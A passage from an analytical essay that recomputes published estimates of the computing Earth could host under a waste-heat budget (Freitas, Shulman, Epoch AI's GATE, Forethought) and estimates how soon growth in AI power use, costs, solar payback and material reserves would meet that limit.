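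The calculation also gives computers the whole heat budget. Adding 100 TW for the rest of the economy brings the total to 600 TW, or 1.2 W/m², which is over the limit. Checking watts per worker would not catch this mistake, because doubling the power also doubles the number of workers. Correcting both mistakes gives 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, about one eleventh of the original answer.

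## Published estimates recomputed on a common basis

Four published estimates of the energy or computation that Earth could support appear to differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because they use different units. They come from a 1999 textbook on nanotechnology, a 2024 interview about the economics of AI, an economic model and a research note on the limits of AI progress.

Each estimate implies a power. Dividing that power by Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m², gives the heat per square metre if all of the power were added heat. Multiplying the power by 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J, the 8-bit efficiency of a whole building of Rubin chips, gives the computing it could run on current hardware. Dividing that computing by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives the number of brain-equivalents. These conversions assume that computers use all of the power, while the base case assumed they use half.

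### Freitas's limit on nanomachines

Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, wanted to know how many microscopic robots could run at the same time worldwide. He starts with the "hypsithermal limit", the point at which heat from human activity begins to seriously affect the planet's energy balance, and sets it at about 10¹⁵ watts. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Active nanorobots release about 10⁷ watts per cubic metre, so 10¹⁵ watts allows 10⁸ cubic metres of them.
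2. At ordinary densities, that volume weighs 10¹¹ kilograms.
3. Shared among 10 billion people, it comes to 10 kilograms and 100 kilowatts each.

If each robot fills a cubic micrometre and uses 10 trillionths of a watt, 100 kilowatts runs 10¹⁶ of them. The limit covers only running machines, so people could own any number of idle ones. Freitas leaves open whether 100 kilowatts, about 40 times present energy use per person, would be enough for everything people might want from such machines, including medicine, manufacturing and transport.

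10¹⁵ watts is 1,000 TW, or 2.0 W/m² averaged over Earth's surface. Under the linear rule of 640 TW per degree, it would eventually warm the planet by about 1.6 °C, placing it between the two larger standard budgets. Freitas does not calculate a computing rate. If all 1,000 TW ran Rubin data centres, they would perform 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s, or 350 brain-equivalents for each of his 10 billion people. If each brain-equivalent used 20 watts, as a human brain does, there would be 5,000 per person.

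The limit depends entirely on the first number, which Freitas calls "a fairly liberal estimate". In support, he cites climatologists who had speculated that 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 1% of incoming sunlight, might melt the polar icecaps. That load would cause about 3 °C of warming under the linear rule, so a limit of half that load is reasonable for someone willing to accept substantial climate change. He also notes that the world's vegetation dissipates about 10¹⁴ watts and plays a major role in the planet's energy balance. This comparison is weaker, because plants affect the climate mainly through evaporation and the colour of the ground.

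His other evidence, data on global warming, points to a much lower limit. He thought it suggested that human energy use, then 12 TW, might already be within a factor of ten of an important threshold. But ten times 12 TW is only 0.24 W/m², enough to warm the planet by about 0.2 °C. The warming in those data came mainly from greenhouse gases, so it is weak evidence of how much waste heat the planet could take.

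Freitas also thought people might insist on a stricter limit of about 10¹³ watts, which he said could cancel the gains from reversible computing and other low-heat technology. The world now uses twice that much power, so this limit would leave no room for growth. It is 100 times lower than his other limit only because it assumes people will accept less change to the climate.

He rejects engineering the planet to escape the limit, arguing that giant sunshades in orbit would devastate photosynthesis or the climate without much reducing the heat at the surface. That is too pessimistic for a load of 1,000 TW. Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight, so a shade would have to block only 0.8% of it to offset that load in the global average. The shade would not remove heat from the places where machines release it, and rainfall could still change.

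Freitas calculates that an Earth with no atmosphere, and therefore no greenhouse gases, could release about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts at its present surface temperature, only about 20 times his limit. He assumes the planet would absorb all the sunlight that reaches it. A real surface would reflect some of that light, which would raise the figure, but the planet would be uninhabitable without an atmosphere.

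### The objection from captured sunlight

A few months before the book's argument became widely available, members of Extropians, a mailing list about future technology, had found its main weakness. In a thread titled *Understanding nanotech*, Robert Bradbury worked out how quickly a household could build a mansion with nanomachines powered by solar collectors on its own land. He warned that if everyone on the planet assembled more than 10 kilograms of material an hour, they would start to strain Earth's capacity to shed heat.

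The programmer Hal Finney (1999) pointed out in *Understanding Nanotech* that sunlight turns into heat anyway, so machines that use it first add no extra heat. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth, or more than 10,000 kilowatts for each of 10 billion people. He calculated that with that much power, the mansion would take four hours instead of five years.

Bradbury then passed on Freitas's answer, a range of 100 to 1,000 kilowatts per person. The published book uses the bottom of this range. *Understanding nanotech* (1999), a reply that is evidently also Finney's, concedes that only a tenth of the 10,000 kilowatts might be usable, and that leaving the oceans alone would remove about three quarters of the resource. It still suggests that two, five or perhaps ten times Freitas's upper figure might be possible.

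Three days later, after reading a draft of the book, Finney understood the limit differently. In *Understanding nanotech*, Finney (1999) writes that the main concern was where the heat is released. If people collected sunlight everywhere and used the power where they live, the oceans would cool and the cities would become extremely hot. Freitas had therefore chosen a ceiling low enough to leave the natural pattern of heat largely intact. Finney lowered his own estimate to 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 kilowatts per person. He doubted that anyone could reach 10,000 without managing the planet's weather and perhaps eliminating plants and animals.

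Bradbury (1999), in *Understanding nanotech*, agreed that almost ten times more power might be possible, but objected that taking all the sunlight would leave no plants and very few animals. Brown (1999), in *Understanding nanotech*, replied that spreading out the waste heat would be a much smaller problem than building the collectors. A message of 31 August, *Understanding nanotech* (1999), adds that fusion or newly found fossil fuels would probably make matters worse because they would add heat to that from sunlight.

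Some of the disagreement came from slips in the units. Bradbury gave Freitas's limit as 10⁴ watts per person, ten times too low, and Brown argued against that figure. Brown was right that 10⁴ watts per person would not overheat the planet. For 10 billion people it adds up to 100 TW, which would cause less than 0.2 °C of warming. The 31 August message has the opposite error and gives a limit within a factor of ten of 10⁵ kilowatts per person. The intended unit must have been watts, because 10⁵ kilowatts each for 10 billion people would be more than five times all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

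Finney's objection is correct in principle, but it raises the limit much less than he hoped. Solar panels that are 20% efficient add 0.2 to 0.4 watts of heat per watt of electricity over dark ground or over the planet as a whole. At that rate, Freitas's 1,000 TW of heat would allow roughly 2,600 to 4,800 TW of electricity, or 260 to 480 kilowatts per person. This is 2.6 to 4.8 times the earlier 100 kilowatts, but below even the lowest of Finney's revised figures.

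The highest figure, 5,000 kilowatts per person, totals 50,000 TW, nearly three times what 20%-efficient solar panels covering the entire planet could deliver.

### Shulman's million watts per person

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses how large an economy could become once machines do all the work. He argues that a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. Robots could build more robots, factories and power plants until they ran out of something they couldn't manufacture, such as sunlight, space for panels, metals or the planet's capacity to shed heat.

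He starts with the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere and assumes people harvest 5 or 10% of it. This is 10,000 to 20,000 TW, or 1.2 to 2.5 million watts for each of about 8 billion people. He rounds the result to a million watts per person, which is 8,000 TW in total, or 4% of the sunlight.

A human brain uses 20 watts and a human body 100. If machines were as efficient as biology, Shulman says, each person's million watts could sustain 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI labour, 10,000 human-sized robots. He lists the two figures one after the other, and a listener could easily add them together. But each is what the full million watts would run on its own:

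1,000,000 W ÷ 20 W = 50,000 brains

1,000,000 W ÷ 100 W = 10,000 bodies

Running both 50,000 brains and 10,000 robots would take two million watts per person. One million watts, split evenly, would run 25,000 brains and 5,000 robots. The 100 watts for a body already include its brain, so the robots would not need extra power for thinking.

For the whole world, the first option gives 400 trillion brain-equivalents, compared with 12.5 trillion in the base case at 20 watts each. The figure is higher only because it assumes 8,000 TW of power instead of 250 TW. Rubin chips using 8,000 TW would perform 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s, or 3,500 brain-equivalents per person. To reach 50,000 per person, hardware would have to become 14 times as efficient, or software would have to do the same work with fewer operations.

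Shulman also compares the brain with an H100, which he considers close to the brain in computing speed. With its surrounding equipment, an H100 needs about 1,500 watts, so a million watts would run fewer than 700 of them. His larger figure is based on the efficiency that biology shows to be possible, which chips had not reached when he spoke.

Shulman values this labour at today's wages. An AI that works all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour earns $876,000, which he rounds to a million dollars. For 50,000 AIs, he gets more than $50 billion per person per year, though the unrounded figure is $44 billion. These figures do not measure how rich people would be, because Shulman expects wages for cognitive work to collapse as it becomes far more abundant than food or energy.

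#### The heat from 8,000 TW

If all 8,000 TW were added heat, it would average 16 W/m². The linear rule gives more than 12 °C of warming, which is probably too low for a load this large. Harvesting a full 10% of the sunlight, 20,000 TW, would fall within the range where the models cited by Abbot and Malani produce a runaway greenhouse.

But Shulman is considering solar power, so the added heat would be smaller and would depend on the panels' efficiency. He mentions efficiencies of 40 or 50%, and a theoretical limit of about 77%. The solar rows below are scaled down from 6,900 TW, the most heat that panels covering the whole planet would add.

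| Source of 8,000 TW of electricity | Added heat | Average over Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, 40% panels on average ground and sea | up to 1,500 TW | 3 W/m² |
| Solar, 20% panels on average ground and sea | up to 3,100 TW | 6 W/m² |
| One watt of heat per watt of electricity | 8,000 TW | 16 W/m² |
| Nuclear plants with steam turbines | 24,000 TW | 47 W/m² |

A million watts per person therefore fits within the largest standard budget, 1,600 TW, only with very efficient panels. These would still cover more than a fifth of the planet, an area equal to about three quarters of all land, and many would have to float. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, an essay on how fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply, estimates that panels on all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW.

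Materials could run short earlier. The same essay estimates that its solar design would need 884 million tonnes of copper for every 1,000 TW, while known reserves are 980 million tonnes. For 6,000 TW it would need about 5,300 million tonnes, three and a half times all identified copper resources. Other conductors could replace some of the copper, so copper is a weaker limit than heat or land.

Shulman tells 80,000 Hours that nuclear fission alone could supply enormous amounts of energy, but that too many reactors would eventually boil the oceans. He suggests that governments might distribute quotas for releasing heat in proportion to population or past economic output, much as they might for carbon dioxide, and that energy-intensive computing could move into space if people wanted to keep the oceans empty. He does not choose a tolerable level of warming and calculate the power from it. His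 million watts is a share of the available sunlight, and whether the resulting warming would be tolerable depends on the panels.

### The cap in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, caps computing at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year. In the model, investment in AI produces more computing, computing automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Without a cap, this loop could increase computing beyond what the planet could support.

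The cap is the product of an energy and an efficiency. For the energy, Epoch AI estimates how much heat Earth radiates in a year, about 5 × 10²⁴ joules, and allows computers 1% of it. For the efficiency, it takes the CMOS ceiling of Ho and colleagues, rounded to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J:

5 × 10²² J per year × 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J = 2.5 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year

The published figure of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year is rounded. A year has 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the year's energy use averages 1,600 TW, or 3.1 W/m² over Earth's surface, the same as the largest standard budget. The computing rate is 6.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is 6,300 trillion brain-equivalents, or about 760,000 for every person alive.

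#### Where the 1% comes from

Epoch AI calculates Earth's heat output from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, treating the planet as a perfect radiator at 300 K. Those inputs give 7.4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, about 50% more than the figure Epoch AI states. Earth actually emits 122,000 TW, or 3.9 × 10²⁴ joules a year, so 1% of its output is about 1,200 TW rather than the 1,600 TW implied by Epoch AI's figure.

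The choice of 1% has a much larger effect, and Epoch AI gives no climate calculation for it. Under the linear rule, 1% means 2.5 °C of warming from computers, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases and from the heat of other human activity.

The paper also describes the energy inconsistently. The appendix describes it as 1% of the heat that Earth gives off. A footnote in the main text describes it as 1% of the planet's annual solar energy budget and multiplies it by 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J to get the same cap. The two amounts are about equal in joules, but they imply different amounts of warming. If computers ran on 1,600 TW of captured sunlight, the added heat could range from 340 TW over dark ground to 2,000 TW over bright desert.

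#### The low and high cases

Users of the model can move the cap across almost seven powers of ten. The parameter appendix explains both ends:

| Case | Energy per year | Average power | Heat over Earth's surface | Efficiency | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 × 10²⁰ J | 16 TW | 0.03 W/m² | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J | 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP/year |
| Default | 5 × 10²² J | 1,600 TW | 3.1 W/m² | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP/year |
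| High | 5 × 10²⁴ J | 160,000 TW | 310 W/m² | 10¹⁷ FLOP/J | 5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP/year |

The low case assumes that computers use as much energy as the whole world uses now, at an efficiency two standard deviations below the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling. Their heat would have almost no effect on the global climate. This case would suit a world that decided never to use much more energy than today. It still allows 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s, because even this pessimistic efficiency is far higher than that of current chips.

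In the high case, computers use as much power as Earth radiates as heat. If this were added heat, Earth would have to radiate more than twice as much energy as it does now. The average surface temperature, calculated from the radiation law without feedbacks, would then be about 81 °C, not far from the boiling-point limit that *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) discusses. If computers instead ran on all the sunlight Earth absorbs, none would be left for plants or anything else. Energy accounts for four of the seven powers of ten between the cases, and most of that energy range is either far below any standard heat budget or far above the level at which the oceans would start to boil away.

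#### What the cap does in the model

GATE does not simply stop the growth of computing at the cap. It reduces the share of the hardware that people can use:

usable computing = *Q* / (1 + *Q*/*C*L)

*Q* is the computing capacity that people have built and *C*L is the cap. The usable share of that capacity is 91% when *Q* is a tenth of the cap and 50% when *Q* equals it. Doubling the hardware at that point raises usable computing by only a third, and usable computing can never exceed *C*L, however much more is built. At their rated speed, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would reach about one part in 160 million of the default cap, so the formula makes no noticeable difference until computing has grown enormously.

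The smooth curve makes the model easier to solve, but a real heat limit would work differently. Half of the allowed computing capacity would release half of the allowed heat, so none of it would need to be switched off, yet the formula makes a third of that capacity unusable. The equation also leaves out temperature and damage from warming, so more heat never makes the economy less productive, as it does in Curtis and Lugauer's model.

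A more serious problem is that the cap is a fixed number of operations, while a heat budget is measured in watts, and the conversion from watts to operations assumes chips at the CMOS ceiling. If hardware stopped improving at Rubin's efficiency, 1,600 TW would support only 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s, or 1.7 × 10³⁵ FLOP per year, about a thousandth of the default cap. Reaching the cap with chips as efficient as those sold by the end of 2025 would take about 40 times as much power as Earth absorbs from the sun.

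The estimates also assume different numerical precisions. Epoch AI's estimate of the existing stock rates an H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, its 16-bit speed, whereas the CMOS ceiling of 5 × 10¹⁵ is for 4-bit operations. At 16 bits, both the ceiling and the cap would be about 16 times lower. If we assume 8-bit operations and count the whole building's energy use, the same 1,600 TW gives 7.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, one eighth of the published figure.

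None of this limits how much useful work AI can do in GATE, because GATE multiplies usable operations by a separate software factor. By default, that factor can grow 10,000-fold according to the parameter table, or 100,000-fold according to the text beside it. But GATE also assumes the hardest tasks need more computing than a brain. It starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10²² FLOP per year, and raises the yearly figure to 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing the cap by that figure gives 200 trillion workers before any software gains, about one thirtieth of the number from brain-equivalents.

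### Forethought's room for more chips

Forethought estimates how far AI could improve before it reached physical limits, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles, and expresses the result as a multiple instead of a total. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that if AI can design better software and chips and run the factories that make the chips, each improvement could speed up the next. The distance to the physical limits then determines how far the process can go. Growth in the number of chips comes last, because it requires robots, mines and new factories.

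The calculation has three steps:

1. Data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, so AI uses 0.1 to 0.3%.
2. AI's share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%.
3. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold.

The last two steps together give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to five powers of ten. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add another nine powers of ten.

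World electricity use averages about 3.5 TW, so 0.1 to 0.3% of it is 3.5 to 10 GW. Multiplying that by 300,000 gives 1,000 to 3,000 TW for AI. If all of it were added heat, it would average 2 to 6 W/m² over Earth's surface. That much power would support 3.5 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s on Rubin chips, or roughly 4 to 11 trillion brain-equivalents.

This calculation includes no temperature or heat budget. Growth stops when people have captured all the sunlight they can, so the answer would be the same whether the planet could shed any amount of heat or 1 TW more would be disastrous.

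The 3,000-fold increase in power is too large. It means 60,000 TW, which would require covering the entire planet with solar panels that are about two thirds efficient. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* expects 6,000 TW from all land, which is about 330 times the 18 TW it uses for present demand. With that factor, the number of chips could grow about 33,000-fold instead of 300,000-fold.

The calculation may also understate the power available to AI. It multiplies AI's share of electricity by the growth in total energy, which assumes that electricity stays at about a sixth of energy use, but solar panels produce only electricity. If AI received 10 to 30% of the 60,000 TW, it would have 6,000 to 18,000 TW, about six times as much as the calculation implies.

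Heat would become a problem well before panels covered the planet, mostly because of the rest of the economy, but a heat limit would not reduce Forethought's figure by much. With a 500 TW budget, computers in the base case get 250 TW, which is 24,000 to 71,000 times the 3.5 to 10 GW that AI was using. That is an increase of 4.4 to 4.9 powers of ten, compared with Forethought's 5.5 before rounding. Davidson and colleagues count a thousandfold increase in effective computing as one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the heat limit would remove between a fifth and two fifths of such a jump. That loss is small compared with the gains they expect from software (about 12 powers of ten) and better chips (6).

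The multiple also goes out of date quickly, because it depends on AI's starting power use. The chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 30 GW, and the same 1,000 to 3,000 TW is only about 33,000 to 100,000 times that.

### Where the estimates differ

| Estimate | Result as published | Implied power | Heat, if all of it were added | Computing on Rubin chips | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
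| Freitas | 100 kW each for 10 billion people | 1,000 TW | 2.0 W/m² | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s | Heat budget, set by judgement |
| Shulman, in 80,000 Hours | 50,000 brain-equivalents or 10,000 robots per person | 8,000 TW | 16 W/m² | 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s | Share of sunlight captured |
| *GATE*, default | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year | 1,600 TW | 3.1 W/m² | 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s | Heat budget times the CMOS ceiling |
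| Forethought | Five powers of ten more chips | 1,000–3,000 TW | 2–6 W/m² | 0.35–1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s | Solar energy captured times AI's share |

With the same chips, the estimates differ by at most a factor of eight. All of them would require more than the 500 TW budget, which allows computers 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s on Rubin chips after the rest of the economy uses its half.

Differences in hardware efficiency account for most of the apparent disagreement. GATE's cap corresponds to about 16 times as many brain-equivalents as Shulman's estimate, although it allows only a fifth as much power. Shulman's 20 watts per brain amounts to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, while GATE's cap works out at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, 80 times higher. The heat budgets of Freitas and GATE differ by only a factor of 1.6, although Freitas's limit is given in kilograms of nanorobots and GATE's in operations. At GATE's efficiency, Freitas's 1,000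 TW would support 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s.

Shulman's power figure is eight times Freitas's, mainly because Shulman counts electricity and Freitas counts heat. Within Freitas's limit of 1,000 TW of added heat, nuclear plants could supply 8 billion people with about 42 kilowatts each, enough for 2,100 brains per person at 20 watts per brain. Solar panels with 40% efficiency, spread over average ground and sea, could supply at least 650 kilowatts per person within the same limit. That is enough for 32,000 brains, two thirds of Shulman's figure.

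The estimates also differ in what the power has to run. Freitas's limit covers every active nanomachine, including those that make goods and treat patients, and Shulman's million watts has to supply robots as well as computers. The 1,600 TW in GATE is for computing alone. Forethought reserves 70 to 90% of electricity for other uses, so its figure for AI is lower than Shulman's even though it assumes people capture more than seven times as much energy.

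## How soon growth would reach the limit

In the base case, computers can use 250 TW, about 8,300 times the 30 GW that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. How long it takes to get there depends on how fast AI's power use grows. If it multiplies by the same factor *g* every year, the time is

*t* = ln(*P*max / *P*now) / ln *g*

*P*now is the present power and *P*max is the power that the heat budget allows. Power grows more slowly than computing because newer chips perform more operations per joule, so

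*g* = *g*C / *g*η

*g*C is the yearly growth in computing capacity and *g*η is the yearly growth in energy efficiency.

Epoch AI finds that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. Efficiency improves about 1.4-fold per year, so power use grows 2.4-fold per year. At that rate, computers' power use would grow 8,300-fold, to 250 TW, in about 10 years (ln 8,300 / ln 2.4 = 9.0 / 0.88), or 2036. The table gives the years from the end of 2025 until computers use half of each heat budget.

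| Heat budget | Power for computing | 2.4-fold a year | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 TW | 25 TW | 8 | 10 | 17 | 37 |
| 500 TW | 250 TW | 10 | 13 | 22 | 50 |
| 1,600 TW | 800 TW | 12 | 15 | 25 | 56 |

The choice of heat budget largely determines the estimate of how much computing Earth could host, but it has little effect on when growth would reach the limit if growth is fast. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a tenfold larger budget delays the limit by only 2.6 years, and raising the budget from 50 to 1,600 TW delays it by four years. At 1.2-fold growth a year, the same increase from 50 to 1,600 TW delays it by 19 years.

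Errors in the starting point matter even less. If AI's power at the end of 2025 was really 18 GW, growth at the fastest rate would reach the limit seven months later than estimated.

### Measured growth rates

The 3.3-fold average includes unusually fast growth in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold per year then, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold per year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin chips ship in volume.

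If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will soon grow at about the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. The stock tripled in 2025. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, it would grow 2.7-fold that year and slightly less the next. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is consistent with this. Dividing that by 1.4 gives power growth of 1.9-fold, close to the yearly doubling that Ostrovsky reports for data centres. Yearly doubling therefore describes current growth better than 2.4-fold growth does, and at that rate power use would reach the 250 TW limit 13 years after the end of 2025.

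Individual companies and sites provide a check on the efficiency trend, because some figures cover both power and computing:

| What is growing | Computing, per year | Power, per year | Implied efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, to early 2025 | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.3-fold |
| OpenAI's data centres, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1-fold | 3.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Largest single data centre, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.4-fold |

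The supercomputer figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which attributes the growth in computing about equally to more chips and faster chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's power rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, while its computing grew 17-fold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months. Epoch AI reports that the single-site record for computing has doubled every seven months.

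OpenAI's growth rate would be too high to use for the whole planet, because the company has been increasing its share of the world's chips. It can do that only until it has most of them.

### When efficiency stops improving

All these times assume that chips' energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year until computers reach the heat limit. Conventional (CMOS) chips have an estimated efficiency ceiling of about 385 times the 2025 stock's average, which the average chip would reach in about 18 years at that rate. After that, power use would have to grow as fast as computing.

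| Growth in computing | Years to 250 TW if efficiency always improves | If it stops at the CMOS ceiling | If it stops now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2.1-fold | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| 1.7-fold | 50 | 29 | 17 |

With the fastest growth, computers reach the heat limit about eight years before they reach the ceiling, so the ceiling makes no difference. With the slowest growth, the ceiling makes them reach the heat limit about 21 years sooner.

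The formula is most sensitive when computing and efficiency grow at similar rates. If computing capacity grew only 1.4-fold a year, power use would not grow until efficiency stopped improving. Long-range forecasts that assume slow growth are therefore much less certain than the 10- or 13-year figures. This comparison covers only the calculation, not whether growth could stay fast for that long.

### What the growth would cost

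If AI's power use grew 2.4-fold a year, it would match the world's current electricity use, about 3.5 TW, in 2031. It would pass the world's current total energy use, 20 TW, in 2033. In the last year before the limit, companies would have to add about 146 TW, seven times that total.

An economy of today's size could not afford this. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If AI's power doubles from 30 to 60 GW over the year, each added gigawatt costs about $33 billion. At that price, 250 TW would cost more than $8,000 trillion, over 70 times annual world output. Replacing the hardware every five years would cost about 15 times the world's output each year.

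On current trends, cheaper chips will not solve this problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the cost of leading systems rose 1.9-fold a year while their power rose 2.0-fold, so the cost per watt hardly changed. A dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, but the chips do about 40% more operations per joule. If spending stayed constant, each year's new chips would therefore need slightly less power than the previous year's.

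So power can grow only about as fast as spending. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by roughly 70% a year. If all AI spending grew at that rate, it would equal today's entire world economic output in about nine years, but would still buy only about 3 TW of new capacity a year. Epoch AI concludes that computing cannot keep scaling at its recent pace for long unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

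Expensive electricity would slow growth less, at least at first. *reversible*, a blog post on the energy use of computing, estimates that electricity made up about 6% of the cost of running Meta's 600,000 H100-equivalents. Doubling the price of power would have cost Meta about as much as a 6% rise in chip prices. The post projects that electricity will cost more than hardware after about eight years, because newer chips draw more power.

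### Growth after full automation

The economy could grow much faster if machines did all the work, as Shulman argues. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables that record what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. He assumes that AI and robots replace every worker but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

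An economy of this kind can use its output to make more of everything it needs, including its workers. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate it could grow. To grow that fast, it would reinvest everything it produced and concentrate on industries such as construction, machinery and metals, which supply the equipment for further growth.

Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the main obstacles one at a time. These are the results with factories running around the clock, apart from maintenance:

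| Included in the calculation | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Also more expensive minerals and fuels | 1.0 year |
| Also the time needed to build and deliver equipment | 1.2 years |
| Also the output that people consume | 2.2 years |

Robots add little to the cost because they would pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, would produce about $260,000 of value a year and cover its price in six weeks.

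Energy production would grow more slowly at first because the economy starts with too few machine tools and too many consumer industries, and power plants need a lot of equipment. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. Binder expects later doublings to take closer to two years than one if the economy stops burning fossil fuels.

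Going from 3.5 TW of electricity to 500 TW takes 7.2 doublings. The first two would take six years and the rest another 5 to 10, so an automated economy could reach the 500 TW heat budget 11 to 16 years after machines took over all work. Extending the present growth in AI's power use gives a similar time, but the 11 to 16 years start only when full automation arrives.

Computers might use less than half of that energy. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, data centres make up only about 0.5% of output, because fairly few chips can direct many machines. The economy could therefore reach the heat limit while computing is still a small part of it. For AI to use 250 TW, people or firms would have to want far more computation than the factories need.

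The main dispute is over whether such growth will happen. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little idea of how likely one is. Binder replies to some of the usual objections. He argues that if machines could do 19 out of 20 tasks, the workers they freed could all do the remaining one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If energy use grew as much, it would rise from 20 TW to 400 TW, close to the 500 TW budget. He also argues that a ban on the robots would be hard to sustain, because any country that allowed them would soon become much richer and more powerful than those that refused.

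That last argument also applies to a heat budget. All countries would share the warming, while the country that ran the computers would keep most of the gain. Setting a limit would require an agreement among the countries capable of this growth, and the agreement would have to work within a few doublings.

### Energy payback and materials

With better technology, energy production could grow even faster. The basic limit is the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited production, the supply of panels could not grow faster than the energy they produce allows.

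Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mainly because they contain enough material to last for decades. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system to last only one year. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, held to the ground by steel staples. It has two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material that manufacturers can deposit cheaply. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night.

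Making the panel takes about 0.1 megajoules per watt, which the panel produces in just over a day. Batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines raise the total to 0.90 megajoules per watt, or 10.4 days of output. Binder then accounts for supply-chain delays and the energy needed to build the factories, which raises the shortest possible doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with delays of up to twelve days at each link in the supply chain, this minimum ranges from about ten days to a month.

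If electricity generation doubled every month, it would grow from 3.5 to 500 TW in a little over seven months. That rate is an upper limit on how fast the energy system could copy itself, and several things would slow it down. Perovskite panels of this type are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Chips and robots need longer supply chains than solar film, and Binder thinks they could well limit growth more than the energy system does.

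Growth at the maximum rate would also leave no power for computers. The share of energy that goes into building more capacity is roughly the growth rate times the payback time, and at the maximum rate that share is 100%. To leave half of the energy for other uses, the system would have to grow about half as fast.

Materials set a limit on size. Dividing the known reserves in Binder's figures by the amount his design needs per terawatt gives the power at which each element would run short:

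| Element | Power that known reserves could support |
|---|---|
| Caesium | at most 60 TW |
| Iodine | 70 TW |
| Tin | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 540 TW |
| Copper | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 3,200 TW |

Reserves are the deposits that companies can mine profitably today, so most of these limits are not fixed. Factories could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and other perovskites may not need caesium. Binder expects tin to become a constraint near 1,000 TW and copper at around 6,000 TW, but by his own figures all identified copper resources would support only about 1,700 TW.

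The one-year lifetime makes recycling essential. At 500 TW, the system would contain about 440 million tonnes of copper. Replacing all of it every year without recycling would use up present reserves in just over two years. An economy that had stopped growing could avoid this by switching to longer-lasting equipment, which takes more energy to make.

None of these materials clearly prevents people from reaching a 500 TW heat budget. Reaching the 1,600 TW budget would require either large new deposits or a design that uses much less tin, nickel and copper.

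### Published dates

Published forecasts range from a few years to several centuries. They differ in what they assume is growing, how fast it grows and which limit it reaches.

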